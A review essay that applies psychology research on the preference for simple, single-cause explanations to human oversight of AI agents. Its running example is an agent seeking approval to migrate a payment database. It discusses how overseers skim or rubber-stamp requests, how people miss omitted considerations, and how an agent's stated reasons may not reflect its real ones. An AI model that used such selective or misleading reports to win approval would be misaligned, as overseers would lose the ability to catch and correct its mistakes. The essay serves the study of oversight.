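# Human preference for simple explanations and its cost in overseeing AI decisions

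## What a report to an overseer has to do

People usually explain an event by citing one or two of its causes, and they tend to favour explanations with fewer causes, sometimes even when a longer explanation is more probable. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied this preference for simple explanations. It matters when a person (the *overseer*) must approve, reject or correct an AI system's decision based on a short text in which the system gives its reasons (the *decision report*). A short report suits the overseer's preference and limited time, but some person or program has chosen which reasons to leave out of it.

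Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks and chooses the steps itself, looks after a company's payment database. One evening it asks its overseer for permission to move the database to a new server tonight rather than on Saturday, and the overseer has two minutes to decide. The agent has weighed nine *considerations*, facts that count for or against the decision. The old server's disk has begun to log errors, and the engineer who knows the database best is on duty tonight and away at the weekend. But salary payments start at six in the morning, which leaves little time to undo a failed move, and nobody has rehearsed restoring the backup. The new server has passed its tests, which supports moving on either date. The other four considerations are similar, and the nine differ a good deal in weight.

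People never review most of what an agent does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of every action as impossible once agents work through long chains of steps, and reserves human decisions for defined points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the AI company Anthropic described a similar shift in its coding agent, where an automated check now reviews most commands in place of the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on, and changes to a payment database are a clear example.

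### Taking it in, and catching the mistake

All nine considerations would fit on a page, but one reason not to list them all is that each brings in more facts. The disk errors have a number, a starting date and a probable cause, the salary run has a size and a deadline, and each of these facts rests on others. A complete account has no natural stopping point, and the overseer has only two minutes.

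Overseers also don't reliably spend the two minutes reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about the permission requests that agents send them. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default (people could choose more than one answer). These answers are self-reported, so the true picture is probably worse. Anthropic's usage figures are somewhat encouraging. Users of its coding agent approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This gap is consistent with people pushing back when they have something worth reading, though plans may also contain more to object to.

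An overseer must therefore be able to understand a decision report and tell from it when the decision is wrong. Either requirement is easy to meet without the other.

One possible report is the agent's *trace*, the record of its steps and its stated reasons. The trace of the database decision contains the salary run, the unrehearsed backup and everything else an overseer would need to refuse. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists how much an overseer would have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the inputs it gives them, its plans, and its exchanges with other programs. All this is dense and arrives faster than people can review it, so the fact that should stop the decision is of little use to an overseer who has two minutes to find it.

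Suppose a report reads, in full: "The disk on the old server is failing, so the database should move tonight." The sentence is easy to understand, but an overseer cannot learn about the salary run from it, and nothing in it suggests that something is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people notice this kind of gap. Each of 800 participants read one AI judgment on a moral scenario, with the reasoning behind it, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. When a critical step had been removed, 39% reported an error, compared with 69% for a planted contradiction and 66% for an invented detail. Some of that 39% were guessing, since 15.5% reported an error in reasoning that had none. The study used moral questions because readers cannot easily check the answer elsewhere. An engineer who happened to remember the salary run would do better,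 but an overseer who already knows what a report leaves out has little need for the report.

Readers' opinion of a report is a poor guide to whether it meets the second demand. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to work out the best age at which to claim a US state pension. After each practice problem, a third of them got no explanation, a third got an empty one that told them nothing new, and a third got an informative one that explained how the answer came about. In a later test without help, the group given informative explanations made smaller errors than the group given empty ones, who did no better than people given none. The informed group also did better than the group given no explanation, but that difference was statistically significant only for the bonus paid for accuracy, not for raw error. Participants nevertheless found the empty and informative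 explanations equally satisfying.

The same caution applies to the more encouraging result in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), where 166 participants compared two ways of explaining why a program had classified a product review as fake. One highlighted the words that most influenced the program's decision, which is faithful to the program but gives a lay reader little to reason with. The other used ordinary language and the cues people themselves look for. It scored higher on understandability, satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness, but an explanation can have all four qualities and still be wrong.

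The second demand on a report is that it let an overseer catch a mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person decide only so far as it lets the person verify the answer. In their example, an AI system reports that a maze has a path from entrance to exit. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the system draws the path, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 experimental comparisons. In the five where the explanation allowed this kind of check, person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not. In the remaining three they did, but the AI's answer and stated confidence had been enough for that without any explanation. Fok and Weld sorted finished studies whose results they knew, so their claim fits past evidence well but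 has not yet successfully predicted new results.

For the database decision, as for most of the tasks in that table, no explanation can prove the answer right the way a drawn path does for a maze. But Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree, and parts of the decision are easy to check against the error log and the payment schedule. Checking has a limit even in the maze. If a drawn path runs through a wall, that path fails, but another may work. Similarly, an overseer who finds that the disk is healthy has refuted the report's reason for moving tonight, but tonight may still be the better date.

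Lumbroso's *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) proposes that every consequential choice come with the condition under which it would have gone the other way, an approach that suits decisions of this looser kind. The paper argues that approval alone is no evidence of oversight, since someone who understands nothing can approve an output. For the database, the condition might be "If the disk were sound, the move would wait until Saturday." Lumbroso concedes that an agent could make such a condition up, but stating one gives the overseer a claim that can be checked and found false. The proposal rests on argument and a few illustrative episodes from Lumbroso's own work, with no controlled test, but it adds only one sentence to a report, which matters when the reader has two minutes.

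### Selection and contrast in everyday explanation

People explain things to one another under much the same constraints, and they usually succeed. Some early AI programs copied part of how they do it. EDGE, a dialogue system by Alison Cawsey, fitted its explanations to its estimate of what the user knew. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that circulated from 2017 and appeared in a journal in 2019, made the general case for learning from human explanation. Miller objected that most AI researchers of the time relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and instead surveyed more than 250 social science publications. Two of the review's main findings bear directly on the decision report. Human explanations are selective and contrastive, and Miller recommended that mach
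explanations be both.

A report first has to select which causes to include. People almost never give or expect a *full explanation*, one that cites every relevant factor. Miller illustrates this with a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used in experiments. Another psychologist, Denis Hilton, traced the story's chain of causes and found more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident. People who explain the crash pick out only a few, and they don't choose at random. In one version, the victim took an unusual route home, and people who imagined how he might have survived tended to change the route. In another, he took his normal route but left early, and more people changed the time.

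Miller distinguishes *causal inference*, which is working out which of several possible causes was present, from *causal selection*, which is choosing which of the known causes to cite. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, oxygen in the atmosphere was a certain cause and faulty seals were only a likely one. "Faulty seals" is still the better explanation, because every launch has oxygen and most have sound seals.

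That comparison with other launches is already a contrast. On Miller's account, people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened *rather than* something else, called the *foil*. A *contrastive explanation* leaves out whatever the fact and the foil share. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, "because she was hot" is a good answer, but it doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain either choice. The overseer is asking why the launch should happen tonight rather than Saturday, so the report can leave out the new server's tests. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found that contrastive explanations were significantly shorter for agents programmed in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.

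Dropping such facts saves time, and it also changes how readers weigh the rest. In an experiment that Miller recounts, Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger told people that a student called David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grades. Irrelevant facts about David made both predictions less extreme. The effect disappeared in a follow-up when participants learned that the facts had been picked at random from David's history. Readers seem to assume that every fact they are given is there for a reason, so a weak consideration dilutes the strong ones. They presumably also assume that anything left out did not matter, which is the more dangerous assumption for an overseer.

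Miller suggests that when the aim is trust, a convincing explanation may serve better than a more likely one that doesn't convince, and that simplicity should count as much as likelihood, or even more. An overseer needs nearly the opposite, because a report that wins approval for a bad decision has failed. Miller's review also cites stricter rules from work by Todd Kulesza and colleagues on song recommendations: be sound, be complete, and don't overwhelm. The first two, Miller notes, conflict with the third. Miller also assumed that a system explaining its own decision can identify the causes with certainty. That no longer holds for agents built on language models, whose stated reasoning may not reflect what drove the action, as Mitchell and colleagues point out.

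Miller has since moved away from the single recommendation with reasons. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) argues for systems that help people weigh several hypotheses, while holding that explanations should still be selective and contrastive. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) develops this proposal, in which the system presents competing hypotheses, each with the evidence for and against it. The overseer would then see the case for tonight beside the case for Saturday, including the salary run. This meets the second demand better, but it makes the report longer, and the evidence still has to be selected.

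### When one cause is the better bet

Preferring explanations with fewer causes can be reasonable. Suppose a server has two symptoms, slow queries and dropped connections. Among servers of this make, 1 in 10 has a faulty disk and 1 in 10 has a faulty network card. These figures are *base rates*, meaning how common each fault is among all such servers, before anyone examines this one. Suppose too that the faults are independent, so having one doesn't change the chance of having the other. Then 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 100 servers, has both faults, and 1/10 × 9/10, or 9 in 100, have a faulty disk without a faulty card.

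Those results are the *prior probabilities* of the two explanations, meaning how probable each is before considering the evidence of the case. Their ratio, the *prior odds*, is 9 to 1 in favor of the disk alone over the pair of faults, so somebody who knew nothing else should bet on the single cause.

But the symptoms count too. *Goodness of fit* is how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Say that a faulty disk alone produces both symptoms only 5% of the time, because it slows queries but seldom drops connections, while the two faults together produce both symptoms 90% of the time. The fit favours the pair by 18 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the fits gives the odds after the evidence:

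(9 : 1) × (1 : 18) = 9 : 18 = 1 : 2

The two-fault explanation is now twice as probable as the disk alone. (The odds compare only these two explanations; a faulty card alone is a third candidate.) The comparison also depends on whether the faults are independent. If overheating tends to ruin the disk and card together, the pair may be nearly as common as either fault, which reduces the single cause's advantage before any symptoms are considered. A single cause is often more probable, but not always, so a reader who prefers it regardless of the numbers will sometimes choose the wrong explanation.

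Simplicity can mislead at two points in the database report. "The disk is failing" is a causal inference from an error log, and two smaller faults might explain the log better. Leaving out the salary run is causal selection, and base rates are irrelevant to whether the overseer needed to know about it.

Whoever prepares such a report first has to find out how readers judge explanations, how strongly the number of causes sways them, and how many considerations they can weigh at once. The preparer needs those answers before deciding how many of the nine reasons to give. The preparer also has to find out whether brevity inflates confidence, leaving an overseer who has read one good reason surer than that reason warrants.

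## How strongly people favour explanations with fewer causes

Psychologists have mostly measured this preference by describing a set of symptoms and asking people what explains them. In 1993 Read and Marcus-Newhall described a woman who had felt tired, gained weight and had an upset stomach. One explanation was that she was pregnant, and the other was that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. Participants preferred the single cause, pregnancy, whether they were judging how good or how probable each explanation was.

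But pregnancy was probably also the more likely explanation. If the three smaller causes are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 10, the probability of all three together is 1 in 1,000. Pregnancy, at 1 in 100, would be less likely than any one of them but ten times as likely as all three together. Read and Marcus-Newhall had asked participants how probable each cause was. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2007) points out that in every story they used, the estimates for the smaller causes, multiplied together, came to less than the estimate for the single cause. Someone with no preference for simplicity would therefore have given the same answers.

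David Lagnado's 1994 master's thesis addressed that problem by telling people how probable each explanation was. A patient had either one disease that caused both symptoms or two diseases that caused one symptom each. Most participants chose whichever explanation was more probable and found the two equally good when the probabilities were equal, so simplicity seemed to have no effect. But the participants were 20 graduate students in computer science, and each saw the same case three times with only the probabilities changed, which made it fairly obvious that they were meant to attend to the probabilities. Lagnado acknowledged this. His result is therefore only weak evidence about readers whose attention hasn't been drawn to the probabilities.

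### One disease or two

Lombrozo's experiments described diseases on an imaginary planet called Zorg, so participants could not already know anything about them. In one case, an alien named Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only purple spots. Participants had to pick the most satisfying explanation for Treda's symptoms.

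In the first experiment, with 48 students, some participants got only this information, without probabilities, and 96% of them chose the single disease. Others chose between two single diseases, one more common than the other, and 92% chose the more common one. Of those who chose one disease over two, 39% said it was more probable, another 39% said it was enough to account for both symptoms, and 17% mentioned simplicity. Judging the single disease more probable is reasonable if all three diseases are about equally rare, and nothing in the story suggested that they weren't.

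The second experiment set simplicity against probability. Each of 144 students read one version of the story, which now included how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. There were eight sets of numbers, each given to 18 students. The odds ranged from the single disease being 15 times as probable as the pair to the pair being ten times as probable. The students weren't told these odds and had to work them out, or sense them, from the three base rates.

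In the set least favourable to the simple answer, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the diseases that cause one each. If those two diseases are independent, the share of aliens with both is

610/750 × 620/750 = 0.813 × 0.827 = 0.672

or about 504 aliens out of 750. The odds are therefore 50 to 504, roughly 1 to 10 against the single disease. Goodness of fit doesn't alter them, because either explanation, if true, would produce both symptoms every time. Even so, 39% of the students who saw these numbers chose the single disease.

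Lombrozo fitted a curve to the choices of all eight groups. The students as a group gave the base rates about the weight they deserved, but they behaved as if the single cause had started out about four times as probable as the pair (the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.3 to 6). The bias can be treated as one more factor in the multiplication. At true odds of 1 to 2 it gives

(1 : 2) × (4 : 1) = 4 : 2 = 2 : 1

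so two students in three, or 67%, should choose the single disease, and 67% did. At true odds of 1 to 10 it gives

(1 : 10) × (4 : 1) = 4 : 10

which is 4 in 14, or 29%, against the 39% who actually chose it.

| True odds, one disease to two | Expected to choose one disease, no bias | Expected with a bias of 4 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 : 1 | 94% | 98% | 94% |
| 9 : 10 | 47% | 78% | 89% |
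| 2 : 3 | 40% | 73% | 61% |
| 1 : 2 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 : 10 | 9% | 29% | 39% |

With 18 students in a group, the prediction at 1 to 10 was off by two people. Part of that error may still not be due to chance, because Lombrozo's curve also gave the base rates slightly less than full weight. Including that raises the prediction to 37%, although this underweighting was itself too small to distinguish from chance.

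The expected figures are based on the generous assumption that an unbiased group divides its choices in proportion to the probabilities. Such a group would still choose the single disease 9% of the time at odds of 1 to 10. A person who always picks the more probable explanation would never choose it at those odds, so by that standard all of the 39% who did were wrong. The figure of 4 is a group average, so some students may have ignored the probabilities entirely while others followed them exactly.

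Given its symptoms, the faulty server described earlier had odds of 1 to 2 against the disk alone. If engineers lean as Lombrozo's students did, about two in three would blame the disk. They may not, because engineers know a good deal about servers, while the students had no prior knowledge of Zorg.

In the third experiment, 108 students learned how common each disease was by looking at aliens instead of reading the frequencies. For each disease, they saw 75 aliens across ten two-second screens, with a visible sign on the sick ones. The bias shrank to about 2, but 41% still chose the single disease when the odds were 10 to 1 against it.

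Afterwards the students estimated how common each disease was. The disease that caused both symptoms had a true frequency of about 7%. At odds of 1 to 2, students who had chosen the pair of diseases estimated 8% on average, and those who had chosen the single disease estimated 19%. At odds of 1 to 10, the estimates were 10% and 29%, but with only 27 students in that group, the difference was not significant on its own. The two sets of students did not differ reliably in their estimates for the other diseases, so those who chose the single disease were not just bad at estimating in general.

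They might have overestimated how common the disease was first and chosen it for that reason. Lombrozo thinks the choice came first, because the inflated estimates appeared only where the simple answer was clearly improbable. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) later varied whether people explained or estimated first, and concluded that committing to a simple but less likely explanation distorts people's memory of what they have seen. An overseer who accepts "the disk is failing" on little evidence may come to believe that disks fail more often than they do, and may then accept the next such report more readily.

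The fourth experiment, with 48 students, used odds of 2 to 3. The story included the number of aliens with both of the smaller diseases, about 73, which participants in the second experiment had to calculate themselves. Fifty aliens had the single disease. Only 17% of the students chose the single disease, compared with 61% at the same odds without that figure.

The extra figure changed people's minds mainly through the information it gave, rather than by hinting that the exercise was about probability. Lombrozo tested this by leaving the figure out for another group and asking them for the most *likely* explanation instead of the most satisfying one. That wording hints at probability at least as strongly as the figure does, yet 46% of the group still chose the single disease.

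### Which causes count

Causes are harder to count when some of them have causes themselves. Suppose one explanation is that an overheated room ruined both a server's disk and its network card. It includes three causes (the heat, the disk failure and the card failure), one more than the explanation that the disk and the card failed separately. Most people would probably still call it simpler, because the heat caused both failures.

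Pacer and Lombrozo named the two ways of counting causes. *Node simplicity* counts every cause in an explanation. *Root simplicity* counts only the causes it leaves unexplained. The overheating story has three nodes and one root, and the story of two separate failures has two nodes and two roots. The two counts are the same in all the alien experiments above, so those experiments could not show which one people use.

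To test whether people count nodes or roots, Pacer and Lombrozo invented diseases that can cause other diseases. In one structure, Hummel's disease can cause both Morad's and Tritchet's, which together produce the symptoms. Participants could say that an alien had all three diseases, or that it had developed Morad's and Tritchet's independently. Someone who counts nodes should prefer the explanation with two diseases, while someone who counts roots should prefer the one with three, because Hummel's is its only root. In another structure, Hummel's can cause Tritchet's, which causes the symptoms. The explanations with and without Hummel's both have one root, so only someone who counts nodes has a reason to leave it out.

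In four experiments, people preferred explanations with fewer root causes. The preference was weaker, but still present, when the evidence favoured the explanation with more root causes, and it was stronger when the root cause was tightly linked to its effects. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that a root cause is compact to remember and pass on, and shows where to intervene. For example, fixing the cooling would prevent both faults, whereas replacing the disk would prevent only one.

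An explanation with fewer causes can therefore be longer. A report that traces two faults back to an overheated room is longer than one that only lists the faults, but readers may still prefer it. The same preference would also draw readers to a report that blames the heat for both faults when the faults were actually unrelated.

These are all experiments on causal inference, whereas choosing which of the nine considerations to mention is causal selection. A reader who likes single causes might well think a report that gives one reason is complete, but Lombrozo's figures don't measure that.

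### Why fewer causes appeal

One account is that people treat simplicity as evidence of probability and rely on it when the probability is hard to work out. In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) gave 233 American adults a story about aliens that contained no numbers. On a 100-point scale, some rated how probable each explanation was and others rated how satisfying it was. Everyone then estimated each explanation's prior probability and goodness of fit, which together ought to determine how probable it is.

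The single disease scored 36 points higher than the pair. Participants gave it a higher prior probability (33% against 23%) and a better fit (81% against 66%), and both help explain its lead. But when Vrantsidis and Lombrozo controlled for these two estimates, the single disease still scored 27 points higher.

In the second study, another 233 people each read one earlier participant's estimates, presented as facts about the planet. The part of the simpler explanation's lead that these estimates could not account for fell from 28 points to 13 in ratings of probability. In ratings of satisfaction, it went from 28 to 24, which was not a significant change.

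People seem to favour simple explanations for two reasons. They use simplicity in place of probabilities they don't have, and do so less when they get the numbers. They also like simple explanations for some further reason, perhaps because such explanations are easier to take in, and better numbers hardly affect that liking. This is awkward for an overseer, because a report can still feel satisfying after its figures have made it less believable.

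A second account concerns the causes that an explanation leaves out. "The clock has misplaced spring-plugs" often means that it has misplaced spring-plugs and nothing else wrong with it, and the "nothing else" has a probability of its own. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham’s Razor*, tested whether people take it into account. Misplaced plugs always make a museum clock run slow and skip hours. Worn gears make it run slow, and a winding malfunction makes it skip. Suppose that each fault is present in 80% of the clocks, independently of the others. A clock with only one fault is then unusual:

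plugs misplaced, gears and winding sound: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032

gears worn, winding faulty, plugs sound: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128

The explanation with two faults is four times as probable. A person who ignores the working parts compares 0.8 for the plugs with 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, for the two faults, and picks the plugs. If each fault is present in only 20% of the clocks, the plugs are the more probable explanation whether or not the person counts the working parts.

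The 291 participants in the first study were unlikely to overlook the absent faults, because the answers stated them explicitly ("not worn gears or a winding malfunction"). Participants gave their judgments on a scale from −5 to 5, scored so that positive numbers favoured the single fault. About half of them judged what was wrong with a clock that already ran slow and skipped hours. This group's average was 1.84 when faults were rare. People who took the absences into account should have favoured two faults just as strongly when faults were common, but the average still favoured the single fault, at 1.13. Among the 96 people in this group whose answers covered both kinds of case, 43% favoured the single fault throughout, and 14% correctly switched to two faults when faults were common. The other participants judged which kind of clock they would be more likely to pick at random. Their averages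 were lower, at 0.82 when faults were rare and 0.11 when they were common, but didn't favour two faults in either case. In that group, 25% favoured the single fault throughout and 12% switched correctly.

The preference for fewer causes shrank in two further studies that made absent causes harder to ignore. In one story, exactly four ounces of oil are missing from a factory's storeroom. Machine A takes four ounces, and machines B and C take two each. If all three had needed oil, eight ounces would be missing, so the reader has to think about which machines were not refilled.

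This neglect makes Lombrozo's alien results look worse in one way. The odds of 1 to 10 count all 50 aliens with the single disease, but at those base rates nearly all of them had at least one other disease too. Fewer than 2 of the 750 aliens would have the single disease alone, and about 471 would have only the other two, so anyone who took the simple answer to mean "this disease and no other" was accepting odds of about 1 to 290. Lombrozo reports that participants did not read it that way, which is partly why the paper uses the more lenient count.

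But neglect of absent causes cannot explain why 39% chose the single disease. The odds of 1 to 10 already leave out the absent causes, so someone who ignored them completely, and made no other mistake, would still have chosen the pair of diseases.

In *Doing things efficiently* (2024), Claudia Sehl, Stephanie Denison and Ori Friedman proposed a third account, which is that people like explanations with few causes for the same reason that they like getting things done in few steps. They ran seven experiments with 2,820 participants. In materials quoted by Rost in *BRAIN LESSONS*, an article for trial lawyers, Gozo flies turn purple if they eat calion, or if they eat both alion and balion. Some participants had to explain why a fly was purple, and others had to choose a way of turning one purple. The two groups made similar choices, as they should if the account is right. When given no statistics,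 both preferred the single mineral, calion.

Both groups often lost or reversed the preference when given statistics on how reliable or widespread the causes were, according to the study's abstract, which is reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions*. The press text above the abstract omits this finding and describes participants as "consistently" favouring the simpler options. In one story Rost quotes, a molecule called cancon makes a rock purple and rough 65% of the time, while ancon makes it purple 90% of the time and bancon makes it rough 90% of the time. Used together, ancon and bancon should produce both effects 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the pair is the better method for somebody who wants a rough purple rock.

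The pair may be the worse explanation for a rock that is already rough and purple, because reliability measures only goodness of fit, and the explanation also depends on how often rocks meet these molecules. If one rock in ten meets each of them, independently, cancon alone is still more likely than the pair, by 0.1 × 0.65 to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.81, or about 8 to 1. Rost reports that participants given reliability figures like these became more likely to choose the pair in both tasks. That is what one would expect from people who judge an explanation as they would a recipe, by how reliably it produces the result. It also suggests that people can favour too many causes when fit is the only number they are given.

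Results from children are harder to square with this account. Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2012), in *Occam’s Rattle*, showed preschoolers a toy with a light and a fan. A red chip turned on the light, a green chip turned on the fan, and a blue chip turned on both. The experimenter then knocked over a bag of chips, apparently by accident, so that one or two fell unseen into the toy, and both parts started. When a red and a green chip were as probable as any combination that included a blue one, 8 of 16 children said that a blue chip had fallen in and only one said a red and a green. (The others mostly named mixtures such as blue and red.)

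If such answers come from a preference for efficient action, children of about that age should also show that preference when they judge actions. In *Evaluating actions*, Sehl, Denison and Friedman (2025) asked three- and four-year-olds which of two characters had done a better job of walking to an object. In the first experiment, the children judged that a character who took a needless detour had done worse, but two follow-up experiments did not reproduce the result. The comparison is loose because these children were on average almost a year younger than those in the toy study, and noticing that a detour was needless takes some imagination.

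The three accounts are compatible. The first is the best supported for judgments of probability, because supplying numbers reduced the bias as it predicts. It doesn't explain why people like simple explanations, but the efficiency account may.

### How far the preference is a mistake

The wording of Lombrozo's question doesn't explain much of the preference for one disease. She asked for the most satisfying explanation, so some of the 39% who chose one disease against odds of 1 to 10 may have done so without believing it. But about half of all the students in the second experiment (51%) justified their choice by its probability. When she asked in the fourth experiment which explanation was most likely, nearly half still gave the less likely one.

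At the end of the second experiment's questionnaire, 69% of students solved a problem that required multiplying two probabilities. Those who solved it were hardly more likely to choose the pair of diseases (the correlation was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero). Many students evidently knew how to combine the base rates but didn't see that the story called for it. When the question asked for the most likely explanation, students who chose the single disease were more likely to have got the multiplication problem wrong.

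Seventeen of the 144 students may have misread "never causes purple spots" to mean that a disease prevents the spots, which would rule out the pair. Excluding these students lowers the bias from about 4 to about 3.

Other students may have doubted that the two diseases occur together as often as chance would predict. Lombrozo asked 20 undergraduates whether having one disease makes a person more or less likely to have another, and they split evenly. The question didn't offer "neither" as an answer, so the split could mean that half of them thought one disease makes another less likely. Anyone who thought so had a good reason to judge the two-disease explanation less probable. The figure of 73 aliens with both diseases would have removed that doubt and also spared students a multiplication, and we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

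Adults also did well when they could see where the probabilities came from. Bonawitz and Lombrozo gave their toy to 64 adults, who had helped count the chips into a clear container. When a red and a green chip together were six times as probable as the alternatives that included a blue chip, 15 of 16 adults chose red and green. Even when the odds were equal, only 6 of 16 chose a single blue chip. Probability alone accounted for the adults' answers, while 5 of 16 children still chose blue when the odds were most against it. In some other settings too, adults show no preference for fewer causes, or prefer more of them.

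*Paradoxical parsimony*, a 2024 conference paper, used simulations to argue that reasoners should favour simple explanations more strongly as the number of hidden variables grows, and found that people's judgments followed this principle. An overseer who knows the server only through the agent's report faces many hidden variables.

In *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations*, 766 people judged which of two explanations was more likely, some aiming for accuracy and others for efficiency. Those aiming for accuracy relied more on simplicity. People generally used simplicity alongside probabilities, not in place of them, and relying on it was associated with slower, more accurate judgments. These results count against the idea that the preference is mainly laziness, but they don't prove that simplicity made people more accurate, because careful people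 may use more of all the information they have.

Without base rates, choosing the single cause is usually sensible, so the 96% who did so in Lombrozo's first experiment made no obvious mistake. People go wrong when they have the figures for a calculation but don't combine them. A report that gives separate failure rates for the disk and the network card leaves its overseer to combine them. In Lombrozo's fourth experiment, the remedy was to also give people the number of cases with both faults.

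## When people prefer explanations with more causes

In Lombrozo's disease experiments, one disease and two diseases fitted the evidence equally well. Outside the laboratory, a single cause often leaves part of the evidence unexplained, and an explanation with more causes may be better because it fits more of the evidence. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, proposed an account of how people weigh simplicity against fit.

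Their example is a plane crash. Either the landing system failed, or the wings and the engine both did. If each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the probability of the pair is 1 in 1,000,000, and the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the landing system. If either explanation would make a crash certain, the crash itself leaves those odds unchanged. But suppose that black smoke came out of the engine beforehand. Say that a failed landing system would be followed by both smoke and a crash only once in 10,000 times, while failed wings and a failed engine would always produce both:

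(1,000 : 1) × (1 : 10,000) = 1,000 : 10,000 = 1 : 10

The two failures are now ten times as probable as the single one.

People rarely have such figures. Johnson and colleagues argue that people instead use two opposing rules of thumb, which the paper calls *opponent heuristics*. People take a small number of causes as a sign of high prior probability, because fewer things had to go wrong. They take a larger number as a sign of good fit, because each extra cause might account for some of the evidence. How much weight they give each rule depends on the situation. Somebody who used only the first rule would never blame both the wings and the engine, whatever the evidence. Calculating the best compromise exactly is usually impossible.

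Some earlier evidence for the second rule came from asking people to choose a curve to fit scattered points. They tended to pick one more complicated than the data justified. They also believed that more complicated curves fit the points more closely, even when the fit was the same.

### Testing the two rules

In the first of five studies, 71 people read a story about elves that contained no numbers. In the story, an infection can cause feverish muffets and wrinkled ears, one disease can cause the feverish muffets, and another can cause the wrinkled ears. About half the participants judged whether a random elf was more likely to have the infection alone or both diseases. They favoured the infection by 2.19 points, on a scale that ran to 5 in either direction. The rest judged whether an elf with the infection alone or an elf with both diseases was more likely to develop both symptoms, and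 they favoured the elf with both diseases by 1.41 points. As the account predicts, people favoured one cause when asked about prior probability and two causes when asked about fit.

If a disease always causes its symptoms, its fit is certain and the second rule doesn't apply. Johnson and colleagues therefore expected a weaker preference for one disease when diseases only sometimes caused their symptoms. In their second study, 66 people saw both kinds of case. To keep the true fits nearly equal, the uncertain cases compared one disease that caused both symptoms 80% of the time with two diseases that each caused one symptom 90% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.8. The preference for the single disease was 3.81 points in the certain cases and 3.00 points in the uncertain ones.

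One possible objection is that participants may only have noticed that 90 is more than 80. Two further versions widened that gap, to 80 against 65 and then 70 against 50, and the preference levelled off at 2.50 and 2.48. This counts against the objection, but not decisively, because the preference still fell between the first two probabilistic versions.

The third study used words instead of percentages. Ninety-nine people, out of 159 recruited, divided 100% among explanations with one, two and three diseases. The single disease got 68% on average when diseases "always" caused their symptoms and 63% when they "sometimes" did. The difference is small, but the single disease's share should have been higher with "sometimes". If "sometimes" means 90% of the time for every disease, one disease produces all the symptoms 90% of the time, two diseases 81% and three diseases 73%.

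The last two studies replaced the elves with four kinds of system: physical systems, biological systems, social systems, and artefacts such as clocks and robots. In one social example, a volleyball team shows good teamwork and positive reinforcement, which might come from "collective flourishing" alone or from mutual trust and precision leadership together. In the fourth study, 174 people judged either prior probability or fit. In the fifth, 390 people judged which explanation was most likely, with causes that were either deterministic or probabilistic. Positive numbers in the table favour the single cause.

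| System | Prior probability | Goodness of fit | Most likely explanation, certain causes | Most likely explanation, chancy causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.11 | −0.10 | 2.76 | 2.15 |
| Biological | 0.90 | −0.29 | 2.59 | 2.15 |
| Artefacts | 0.75 | −0.75 | 2.32 | 1.81 |
| Social | −0.08 | −1.00 | 1.81 | 1.22 |

The preference for one cause was strongest for physical systems and weakest for social ones, where people generally expect events to have many causes. A database server is an artefact, so an engineer's preference for one cause when explaining its behaviour might lie between the two.

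Johnson and colleagues also acknowledge a puzzle in the table. For social systems, people gave the single cause no advantage in prior probability and thought that two causes fitted better. Combining those judgments should favour two causes, yet people still judged the single cause more likely. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the stated percentages discouraged participants from using complexity as a sign of fit. That may be right, but it means that the account is better at predicting when the preference for fewer causes will weaken than when it will reverse. On average, people did not judge the explanation with more causes to be more likely in any of the five studies.

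The second rule is also less well established than the first. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that people thought a single disease fitted the evidence better than two, the opposite of the result with the elves. A supplementary study reproduced both results and found that the difference was partly due to wording, which affected how readily readers assumed that one disease's two symptoms would occur together.

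Suppose, for example, that every disease takes effect half the time. A single disease that causes both symptoms together produces the pair 1/2 of the time, while two diseases that must both take effect produce it 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4, of the time. But if the single disease usually causes only one of the two symptoms, the two diseases may explain the pair better. Participants in the two sets of experiments may have reasoned sensibly but understood the stories differently.

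### Several causes of one event

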